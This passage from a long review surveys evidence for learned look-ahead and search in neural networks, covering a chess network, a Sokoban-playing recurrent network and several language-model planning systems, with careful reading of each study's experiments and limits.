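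But each candidate is only the last word of a line. A course of action would also include the words that lead to it, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude had worked out "a powerful habit" before the researchers removed "rabbit". It may have composed that line only as it wrote it.

There is also no direct evidence that Claude compared the candidates by value. Both "rabbit" and "habit" fit the rhyme, and "rabbit" also goes with carrots, while "habit" goes with having to grab something. If the features just add up these influences, the candidate with more support will be chosen without any assessment of the line it would produce. One could call that support a score, and training may well have taught Claude to give more of it to endings that tend to make good couplets, but this would be an amortised policy for choosing endings. To show a comparison by value, researchers would have to change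 how well one of the lines would turn out without changing how strongly the first line suggests its last word, and none of these studies does that.

The injected words give some evidence that Claude doesn't check its planned ending while writing the line. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so a check against the requirements of a couplet should often have rejected them. Yet Claude usually wrote a sensible line leading to "green". The artificially strong injection may have overwhelmed a check, or Claude may have compared its candidates before the line break and then stopped.

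## Look-ahead and search in networks trained to play chess and Sokoban

It is hard to test whether Claude compared "rabbit" with "habit", partly because nobody can say exactly how good a line ending in each word would have been. In board games, by contrast, the rules fix where every move leads, and a program can often work out the best sequence of moves, even if the player never takes it. Researchers who think they have found a plan in a network's hidden states can check it against the rules and the network's next moves.

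This section examines two networks that are not language models. One chooses moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It is a transformer, but its input is a board of 64 squares that can all attend to one another, and its output is a move. The other plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and is not a transformer. Evidence from these networks can't establish that a language model plans, but it can show that training sometimes produces look-ahead, or even search, that no programmer wrote. The Sokoban network is the cleaner example because it learned only from rewards, while Leela's network learned to predict the results of a search program.

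### Three tests on a chess network

Leela normally runs its network inside a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 with one forward pass per move. It is at least as strong as the searchless network that learned from Stockfish, so it is a good choice for studying what such networks do internally.

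The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with the pawn on the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

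The first test was activation patching. The researchers altered each puzzle's board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected the full network's move but had very little effect on the smaller network's. They then patched hidden states from the altered board into a run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect using the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives it.

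Replacing the state at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination naturally matter too. Among the remaining 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which turns 50% into 37%. So when the network chooses the knight move, it relies on information at the square where the rook will later land.

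In the later layers, the important square is g6 instead of h4, which suggests that something carries information from h4 to g6. The second test identified a likely carrier, an attention head in layer 12 called L12H12, which often attends from the first move's destination to the third's. The researchers set that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

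They also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In each puzzle, they stopped the heads for the piece that made the third move from reading that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued past the third move. Blocking the heads for a different piece had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute where a piece could move from a square it hasn't reached yet.

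The third test was a probe. Given the destination $t_1$ of the first move, it scores every square $y$ as a possible destination $t_3$ of the third:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the hidden state at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned during training. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. The first probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

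The patching and the cut attention weight show that the network also uses this information, so this counts as look-ahead by the definition used for language models. But the evidence comes from selected positions. The effects were strongest in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and filtering raised the share of such puzzles from 47% to 83%. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

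### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination better than the same probe on a random network, but with low accuracy. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest look-ahead Cruz could detect, and the network doesn't reliably look that far ahead.

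L12H12 carries information back mainly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves somewhere else. This pattern matters whether it occurs at moves one to three or later in the line. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. This looks more like a set of learned mechanisms for common tactical patterns, which the network can reuse at different depths, than a general simulator of chess. Cruz concedes that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

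To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. The moves begin two lines, A and B. Patching the destination square of B's *third* move often made A's *first* move more likely, and vice versa.

Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. That seems right in that the network represents later moves from both lines, and each line's later move affects its own first move. But this isn't yet evidence that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens B will strengthen A, even if the two lines never interact inside the network. In fact, L12H12 seemed to carry information back separately within each line.

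### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network can also look ahead and find the winning move, but then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading a move from every layer of Leela's network. For each layer, they switched off everything that later layers would add and passed the result to the output stage, which shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped there.

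The network's preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that calls for a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice leads at layer 6 with a probability of 27%. A queen check that loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12. In the final output, the sacrifice leads with 88%. In a tournament between the layers, moves read from the penultimate layer earned a rating of 1670 and the full network earned 2268, so the last layer usually improves play a great deal.

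Sometimes the network finds the solution at an intermediate layer but doesn't output it. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" that it solved at some intermediate layer but not in its output. They counted a puzzle only if the full network gave more than half its probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board, so the network could follow the winning line after it had begun. Nearly half of these lines end in checkmate.

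Of the forgotten puzzles, 63.4% were still solved after the last attention step, so only the final MLP could have spoiled them. This makes it less likely that one of the many layers had merely hit on the right move by luck. The look-ahead tests also gave much the same results as on solved puzzles. The third move's destination mattered in the middle layers, and the probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Among puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the penultimate layer still ranked the right move first, cutting the one weight in L12H12 displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. Look-ahead therefore contributed to the correct intermediate answer in a good share of these puzzles, though the figure doesn't show that it did so in all of them.

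What replaces the solution is usually a quiet move. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a move that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, in the chess player's sense of keeping one's king protected and one's pieces out of danger. They measured it with

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

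where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $c(s)$ and $c(s_m)$ score the position before and after the move on something like king safety. A positive value means that the layer tends to favour moves that raise the score. Earlier layers leaned towards attack, while later ones put more weight on their own king's safety and on reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers found the direction in the hidden states that made the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the opposite way at layer 13, just before the solutions disappear. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

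On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so only part of this improvement comes from uncovering finished answers. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Still, the much higher rate for forgotten puzzles supports the claim that caution was suppressing solutions the network had computed.

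Leela's network favours cautious moves on the forgotten puzzles even though its training target favours the correct ones. The network learns to predict how often a tree search will visit each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network probably errs because safe play works in most ordinary games, and this tendency carries over to positions where it doesn't. Other Leela networks also forget puzzles, but the researchers looked for the cause in only one, and they haven't worked out how its last layer produces the preference for cautious moves.

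A network can look ahead and still not act on what it computes, so a bad move doesn't prove that it failed to look ahead. Similarly, a language model that fails a planning test may still have computed the answer internally. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier cases in which language models had a correct answer in their middle layers but lost it after being shown false examples or because they tended to agree with the user.

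### A network that gains from waiting

Using chess puzzles, researchers have found parts of a look-ahead mechanism. They have found a more nearly complete one in a Sokoban-playing network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed at DeepMind and described in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets.

The network has three layers, and the program runs them three times before every move, for nine steps in sequence. Each layer keeps a grid of hidden states that matches the board square by square, and the grid carries over from one move to the next. The training was model-free, meaning that the network learned from rewards alone, without search or a programmed model of the rules. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels. A larger conventional image network solved 96%, and a network with a built-in way to simulate future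 moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved like a planner, without examining its internal workings. By their definition, a planner copes with new layouts, learns from fairly little data and makes good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they made the network wait at the start of a level, processing the same board several times before moving, and it solved considerably more levels. A later copy of the network solved 4.7% more after seeing the first board ten times. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the gain from waiting appears within the first 70 million steps of training, then keeps growing on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones.

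The benefit of seeing the same board again is a good reason to look for a plan in the network, but it doesn't prove there is one. A fixed rule that maps each board straight to a move would gain nothing from the repetition, but a network of this kind may need the extra time for reasons other than planning. Each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so it may take several rounds for one side of the board to affect the other.

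### Reading a plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network. They say a network plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They trained linear probes to predict whether the player would later step onto each square and, if so, from which side. Other probes predicted whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, in which direction. The correct answers came from letting the network finish each level and recording what happened. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, and its possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes given the square's contents on the board, even when the contents of the eight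 neighbouring squares were included.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, and researchers can watch these paths change while the network runs. In one level, the network first forms an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it switches a box to a different target. Some paths grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. When Bush and colleagues altered the representation of a plan, they could steer the network into following a different one, so the represented plan influences what the network does. These plans appear at about the same point in training as the gain from waiting.

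The pictures of routes being dropped and replaced suggest that the network evaluates routes, but researchers had to examine its weights to learn how.

### How the path gets built

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They didn't need probes. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and many of these channels have a simple meaning. In a "push right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will get pushed right. They identified 59 of the channels as path channels, which hold the future moves of the boxes or the player. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can store two pushes from the same square in different directions at different times.

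The network builds a path in four stages.

**Starting.** The first layers respond to boxes, targets and the player by activating path channels on the squares beside them.

**Extending.** The network's kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square, copy activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7, so that the network needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. In simplified form, the channel fills up like this:

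| Stage | Squares with a planned push to the right |
|---|---|
| start | 1 and 6 |
| one extension | 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
| two extensions | 1 to 6 |

Working from the box alone would take five extensions. Other kernels make a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. These weights encode where a box ends up after each push, so they amount to part of a transition rule. The network learned this without being given the rule.

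**Pruning.** Walls produce negative numbers, and the kernels that extend a path also carry them back along it, erasing the steps that led to the wall. In one large level, a path growing from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another. The negative signal travelled back and weakened the path at the junction until the other branch could grow and meet the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall instead of backing up. They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a path had suddenly faded next to a negative number. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

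When a box can leave a square in two directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one gained a slight advantage, which grew until only that route remained active. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

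To check that these channels carry the long-term plan, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The network lost its memory of the plan but could still respond to the board.

| Channels erased | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
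| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The first comparison erases more channels from one group than from the other, so the middle row compares equal numbers. The path channels still matter about four times as much. In 86.3% of attempts, editing a box's path channels also changed the network's next move to one the researchers had picked.

Researchers understand the mechanism well enough to repair a failure. The network learned on boards ten squares wide, and on much larger ones its paths fade before the two ends meet. On a zigzag level that researchers can make any size, it fails beyond 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve the level up to 25 squares. Four more networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including what makes the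 network switch from one box to another, and why moving an obstacle slightly can change its route for no good reason.

### The two networks and the five signs

| Sign | Leela's network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a later step is present | yes | yes |
| It shapes the earlier step | yes, in hard puzzles | yes |
| Several alternatives are represented | probably | yes |
| The choice follows a comparison by value | not shown | partly |
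| The process controls what it examines and for how long | no | perhaps for how long |

The fourth row is the most difficult. Besides choosing moves, Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. At least in these puzzles, then, the network's choice doesn't follow its own estimates for the two resulting positions. However, the researchers had to feed in each new position separately to get these estimates, and the network may not have access to them while it chooses. Nobody has tested whether it compares lines by value in the puzzles it gets right.

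The Sokoban network has a better claim. Its path channels pass positive and negative signals back to earlier squares, as value backup does, and the strongest path wins. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in these channels to an internal value function. But each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a good value function should prefer short paths, and this one doesn't measure length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The longer path won when both were two squares from the target, but lost when it was three squares away and the shorter path was two.

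The network appears to favour whichever path connects first with enough strength. In normal play this is usually the shorter path, because paths grow only a few squares at a time. The network therefore does compare paths, but crudely. It separates open paths from blocked ones and tends to find short ones without calculating their lengths.

The network fits the definition of search in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by members of the same team, if being the first to connect counts as a criterion for picking the best plan. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The evidence supports the search half of that claim well, but it is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, because its preference for short paths exists only in the speed at which they grow.

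Leela's network has no meta-level control, because it always runs its 15 layers once and can't spend longer on a hard position. The full engine can, but it does so with a search algorithm that its programmers wrote.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by researchers who rebuilt the Sokoban network, reports that the network often walks back and forth before it starts on a level, probably to gain time for more computation. Its plan changes faster while it paces than at other times. Solving a level earns a reward of 10 and each wasted step subtracts 0.1, so an extra step of computation increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

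If the network paused when another step was worth that much and moved when it wasn't, it would have learned a stopping rule like the one Russell and Wefald programmed by hand. A simpler explanation is that the network takes its next move from the path channels and might wander until they settle on one path. It would then still wait longer on confusing levels, but it would also wait when two routes were equally good and further computation couldn't improve the result. Under either explanation, the network controls only the timing. The same kernels extend every open path at once, and nobody has found a part of the network that chooses which path to examine next.

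## Systems that add a search loop, and control over when it runs

The Sokoban network learned to search without anyone programming it to, but developers of language-model systems often supply the search loop themselves. The options can be stored in an outside program's memory, in text that the model writes, or in hidden states. An outside program records every option with its score, so anyone can look up why it chose one. With text, a reader first has to find out whether the written comparison determined the choice. With hidden states, it may be unclear whether they contain any options.

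### Search run by an outside program

Two systems from 2023 established the basic design. In Tree of Thoughts, a program prompts a language model to propose several possible next steps and rate how promising each partial solution is, and searches the resulting tree. RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", also uses the model as a simulator to predict the state that each action leads to.

Both systems rely on the model's judgement, but LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses external verifiers instead. The model writes a whole plan, the verifiers check it, and any errors they find go into the next prompt. If the verifiers catch every error, the loop never approves an invalid plan. But somebody has to write the verifiers, which is hard for a task like planning a holiday.

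GPT-4 had been a poor critic of its own plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tried again with newer models and more detailed instructions:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model goes through the plan action by action. It checks that each action is legal, writes down the resulting state, and finally gives a verdict on the plan.
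3. If the verdict is negative, the plan and the criticism go into the next planning prompt. The loop ends when the model accepts a plan or after ten rounds of criticism.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. In the last column, the validator VAL did the checking instead of the model.

| Tasks | No checking | Model checks | VAL checks |
|---|---|---|---|
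| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| The same, misleading names | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

In the top two rows, the model criticised each plan five times and the majority verdict counted.

The gains from criticism depended heavily on the detailed instructions. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the domain's rules and the instruction to verify each action, ten rounds of criticism raised success on a set of 3–7-block tasks from 56.1% to only 57.5%. This suggests that useful criticism requires simulating the plan.

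The critic's most common mistake was accepting a wrong plan, which also ends the loop. A better critic would help most on the 3–7-block tasks, where the score with VAL's feedback is 13 points higher. It would hardly help on the tasks with misleading names, because even with VAL's feedback the model failed to propose a valid plan for 63% of them.

This loop takes the first plan that the model accepts, without comparing it with others. This is fine if any valid plan will do, but the loop cannot choose the shorter of two valid plans.

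### A board-game model with search outside and inside

Games are a better test of comparison, because a legal move can still be a bad one. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained only on text records of games. MAV can list the legal moves in a position with each one's chance of winning, and can write out the position that results from a given move. It supplies both the transition rule and the scores that a search needs, although it can't hold a conversation.

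In external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT:

1. MAV lists the moves from the current position with their values, and the program turns these into starting probabilities.
2. The program follows a line of moves down the tree. It favours moves with high values and high starting probabilities, and moves that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it asks MAV for that position's moves and values. The highest value becomes the value of the position.
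4. The program backs this value up along the line it followed.
5. After a fixed number of these simulations, it chooses a move.

The starting probabilities are

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_k(s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where $\pi_k$ spreads probability over the $k$ moves with the highest values, $n$ is the number of legal moves, and the small number $\varepsilon$ keeps every move in play. Without it, the program might never look at a sacrifice that MAV had undervalued.

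These are the Elo ratings from the researchers' own tournaments, which are comparable only within a column:

| | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAV, no search | 1367 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 simulations | 1435 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 simulations | 1592 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 simulations | 1633 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 simulations | 1707 | – | – |

In chess, 2,000 simulations add 340 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 88% against the version without search. The gains in Connect Four and Hex look slightly too large, because the versions without search used a cruder way of reading MAV's values, which lowered its rating by 50 points in chess. In Hex, a conventional game engine also supplied the rules. Schultz and colleagues convert the best chess result to 3209 on an outside scale for chess engines, but warn that such estimates are inaccurate for the versions that search, because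 they are too slow for the fast games the scale is based on.

Without search, MAV is about as strong as the searchless chess network that learned from Stockfish. So even a very good amortised policy gains from simulating moves when it plays, and it can simulate them itself.

To train MAV to search internally, the researchers fine-tuned it on search trees written as text. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. MAV then writes the tree, scores the positions, backs up the values and outputs a move, all in one response. In one position it first ranked a move to d6 highest, but after looking at the replies to three candidates it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

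MAV played better when it wrote a larger tree. In the four-in-a-row tournament, language models seemed to act mostly on their shallowest evaluations, but MAV was trained on examples of passing deeper values back up the tree. A larger tree also gives the model more forward passes, which may explain some or all of the improvement. Researchers could test whether the written values decide the move by changing one and letting MAV finish.

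Each system divides the work of the loop differently:

| System | Proposes | Simulates | Scores | Selects | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | model | model, by writing steps | model | program | program |
| RAP | model | model | model | program | program |
| LLM-Modulo | model | verifiers | verifiers | first plan to pass | verifiers or round limit |
| Self-critique | model | model | model | first plan accepted | model or round limit |
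| MAV, external | model | model | model | program | program |
| MAV, internal | model | model | model | model | model, at the size set in the prompt |

People set the goal in all six, through a task description or the rules of a game.

### Alternatives in a hidden state

A model that searches in writing has to put its options into words one at a time. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method meant to avoid this. Like latent lookahead, Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state, which the paper calls a continuous thought, back in as the next input, but it doesn't train these states to predict particular upcoming tokens. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with continuous thoughts one step at a time.

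The main test of planning was ProsQA, in which the model must follow a chain of statements, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", to work out which of two categories something belongs to. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got 97.0% right with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, written reasoning did better, with 42.9% right compared with 34.1% for continuous thoughts.

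Hao and colleagues also argued that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which examines all the nearest options before going further. To see what a thought contained, they made the model continue in words after it. In one example, the model had four possible categories after the first thought and gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After the second thought, it gave 87% to a category that follows from one of the other three. They interpreted these probabilities as estimates of how likely each branch is to reach the answer. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) adds a theoretical account of how training could lead a model to keep several routes in one state, even if each training example shows only one.

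In the same study, the model still scored 96.6% when the researchers replaced the continuous thoughts with identical "pause" tokens but kept the gradual training. With no thoughts at all, it scored 95.5%. The gradual training therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from Coconut models after training. Across four fine-tuned models, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the first hidden state they read, so these models seem to solve the problem in a single forward pass and carry the answer forward.

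Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch behaved differently. Their thoughts gave most of the probability to the correct next step and some to other possible steps. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, so this model clearly depends on them. But 13.8% is much worse than guessing between two answers, so removing the thoughts may also have disrupted how the model produces an answer. As with latent lookahead, giving some probability to a wrong step does not necessarily mean that the model has simulated what follows it.

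In Coconut, a single network proposes, simulates and scores, if these are separate steps at all, and the question sets the goal. The experimenters usually fixed the number of thoughts. They also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, and it worked about as well as using a fixed number.

### A looped model that changes its answer

Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because its training used varying numbers of loops, the output layers can turn the hidden state after any loop into a prediction. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) uses these predictions to track the model's answers to 260 four-choice questions over 30 loops.

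At first Huginn spreads probability fairly evenly over the four answers. Then one answer becomes the most likely, often a wrong one close in meaning to the question. For example, when told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are classified as, Huginn first favors "fish", then switches to "echinoderm".

Huginn reversed itself like this in 32% of cases. Cui and Ye counted a reversal only if each answer had led for at least three loops. In 72% of the reversals, the answer it gave up was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% of the reversals it ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher with a reversal than without one. If this is a relative difference, accuracy without a reversal was about 39%. Huginn is therefore not very good at these questions, even when it reverses itself.

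They also replaced the plausible wrong answers with absurd ones. The probabilities took 54% more loops to settle with the plausible wrong answers than with the absurd ones. The absurd answers therefore reduced the number of loops by about 35%, rather than the 54% reported in the paper's abstract. When none of the four answers was correct, the probabilities never settled.

Huginn gives some probability to several options and sometimes changes which one it ranks highest, and harder choices take it longer. But choosing among four given answers is a limited test of planning. The model doesn't have to come up with the options, and each one is a word or a phrase instead of a course of action. There are no intermediate states to simulate and no later rewards to pass back to earlier steps. An even spread of probability at the start may only mean that the model hasn't finished processing the question.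 The experimenters also ran all 30 loops every time, so Huginn didn't stop when it had found an answer. A better test would give it a maze in which the first step that looks best leads to a dead end several moves later.

### How often to plan

A search loop can also run too often. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, explore unfamiliar graphs and play Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. They told it to write a plan before every action, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both environments, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

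An agent without a plan can lack direction, but one that keeps replanning may change course before it has finished anything. Paglieri and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition for making a new plan:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{new plan}) - V(\text{old plan})\big] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{instability}}$$

This resembles the value of computation, except that thinking can also make behaviour worse. For example, a courier who recalculates the route at every junction may drive back and forth between two roads.

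They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Llama model that could choose at each step whether to write a plan. The reward was the model's progress in Crafter minus a penalty for the tokens in its plans. It learned faster than a model trained without plans, and reached the game's harder objectives more consistently. The model has learned a policy for when to plan and doesn't calculate the two sides of the condition. It writes one plan at a time, without having to compare it with another.

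### SR²AM and the decision to simulate

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, separate this decision more explicitly. Their system SR²AM, from May 2026, answers questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, with a search engine, a browser and a place to run code. Before each action, the model goes through up to three stages in its reasoning. A configurator, the same name that LeCun used, decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. If it calls for a plan, a planner writes down the current state, a proposed action, the state it expects to result, and so on. An actor then does the detailed reasoning and chooses the next tool call. In symbols,

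$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{u,\,c} p_{\text{actor}}(a \mid s, c)\; p_{\text{planner}}(c \mid s, u)\; p_{\text{configurator}}(u \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the model's current view of the situation, $u$ the configurator's decision, $c$ the plan and $a$ the action.

One language model generates all three stages as text. To train the 30-billion-parameter version, the researchers collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and had an annotator model add configurator decisions and plans to them. The model first learned to imitate these annotated traces, then was trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

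It averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same tools. MiroThinker, a system of about the same size as SR²AM, scored 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens. To see which parts mattered, Deng and colleagues removed them from the training data one at a time and tested the results on a sample of 330 questions:

| Training | Correct | Reasoning tokens |
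|---|---|---|
| All parts | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| No free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| Plans as loose text, without predicted states | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| No option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No limit on plan length for web tasks | 65.3% | 4,829 |
| DeepSeek's original traces | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| All parts, then reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 5,414 |

Each score is based on three attempts at every question, so chance could produce differences of one or two points. The table is therefore weak evidence that either the explicit simulation or the option to skip it improves accuracy. Without the simulation format, the model could still look ahead in ordinary prose, so that row tests the format more than simulation itself. The large drop came from removing the free-form reasoning, but this also removed three-quarters of the tokens. The option to skip planning saved about 10% of the tokens,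 but the model trained on DeepSeek's original traces used even fewer.

Reinforcement learning made the average plan 23% longer but hardly changed how often the model planned. After training, about 71% of turns had a single-step plan, 14% had no plan, and only 15% had a plan of two or more steps. However, one step can stand for several actions.

SR²AM decides whether to simulate and how far, which is a form of meta-level control. It is less clear whether it compares options. The planner proposes actions and predicts their results, but the finished plan records only one line of action. Any scoring of that line against others would happen in the free-form reasoning, which has no separate record of scores. The model stops when it answers or reaches a limit on actions, and the goal comes from the user's question.

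### Putting a price on thought

Russell and Wefald's programs estimated what a computation was worth before they ran it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use a related idea during training. They score a reasoning trace $z$ for a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$ as

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \cdot \text{length}(z)$$

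Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the answer, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for each token. A trace that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% receives a reward of about 1.39 before the length penalty. A trace that raises it from 90% to 95% receives only 0.05. The model writes four traces for each question, and training reinforces those that score above the average.

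Llama 3.1 8B then averaged 63.5% accuracy on four kinds of question, with 146 tokens of reasoning. A standard method that only selects for correct answers gave 61.9% with 215 tokens. The model wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, so it had not simply learned to be brief.

This formula differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, it needs the correct answer, so the model can't apply it to a new question and has to rely on what it learned about which questions deserve more thought. Second, it rewards extra confidence in an answer the model would have given anyway, while a computation has value in Russell and Wefald's sense only if it might change the choice. The model proposes the reasoning and decides when to stop, but the method doesn't require it to simulate or compare courses of action. The goal comes from the researchers' questions and the penalty on tokens.

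*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also controls the direction of thought. At the end of each reasoning step, a program tries several ways to start the next one, such as "Wait", "So" or "Then". It runs the model on each word and scores the options for likely success and for progress towards an answer. It then picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. On two small models, this raised average accuracy by about four percentage points and shortened the reasoning by 22%. The program does compare options, but they are ways to continue thinking, and it looks only one token ahead.

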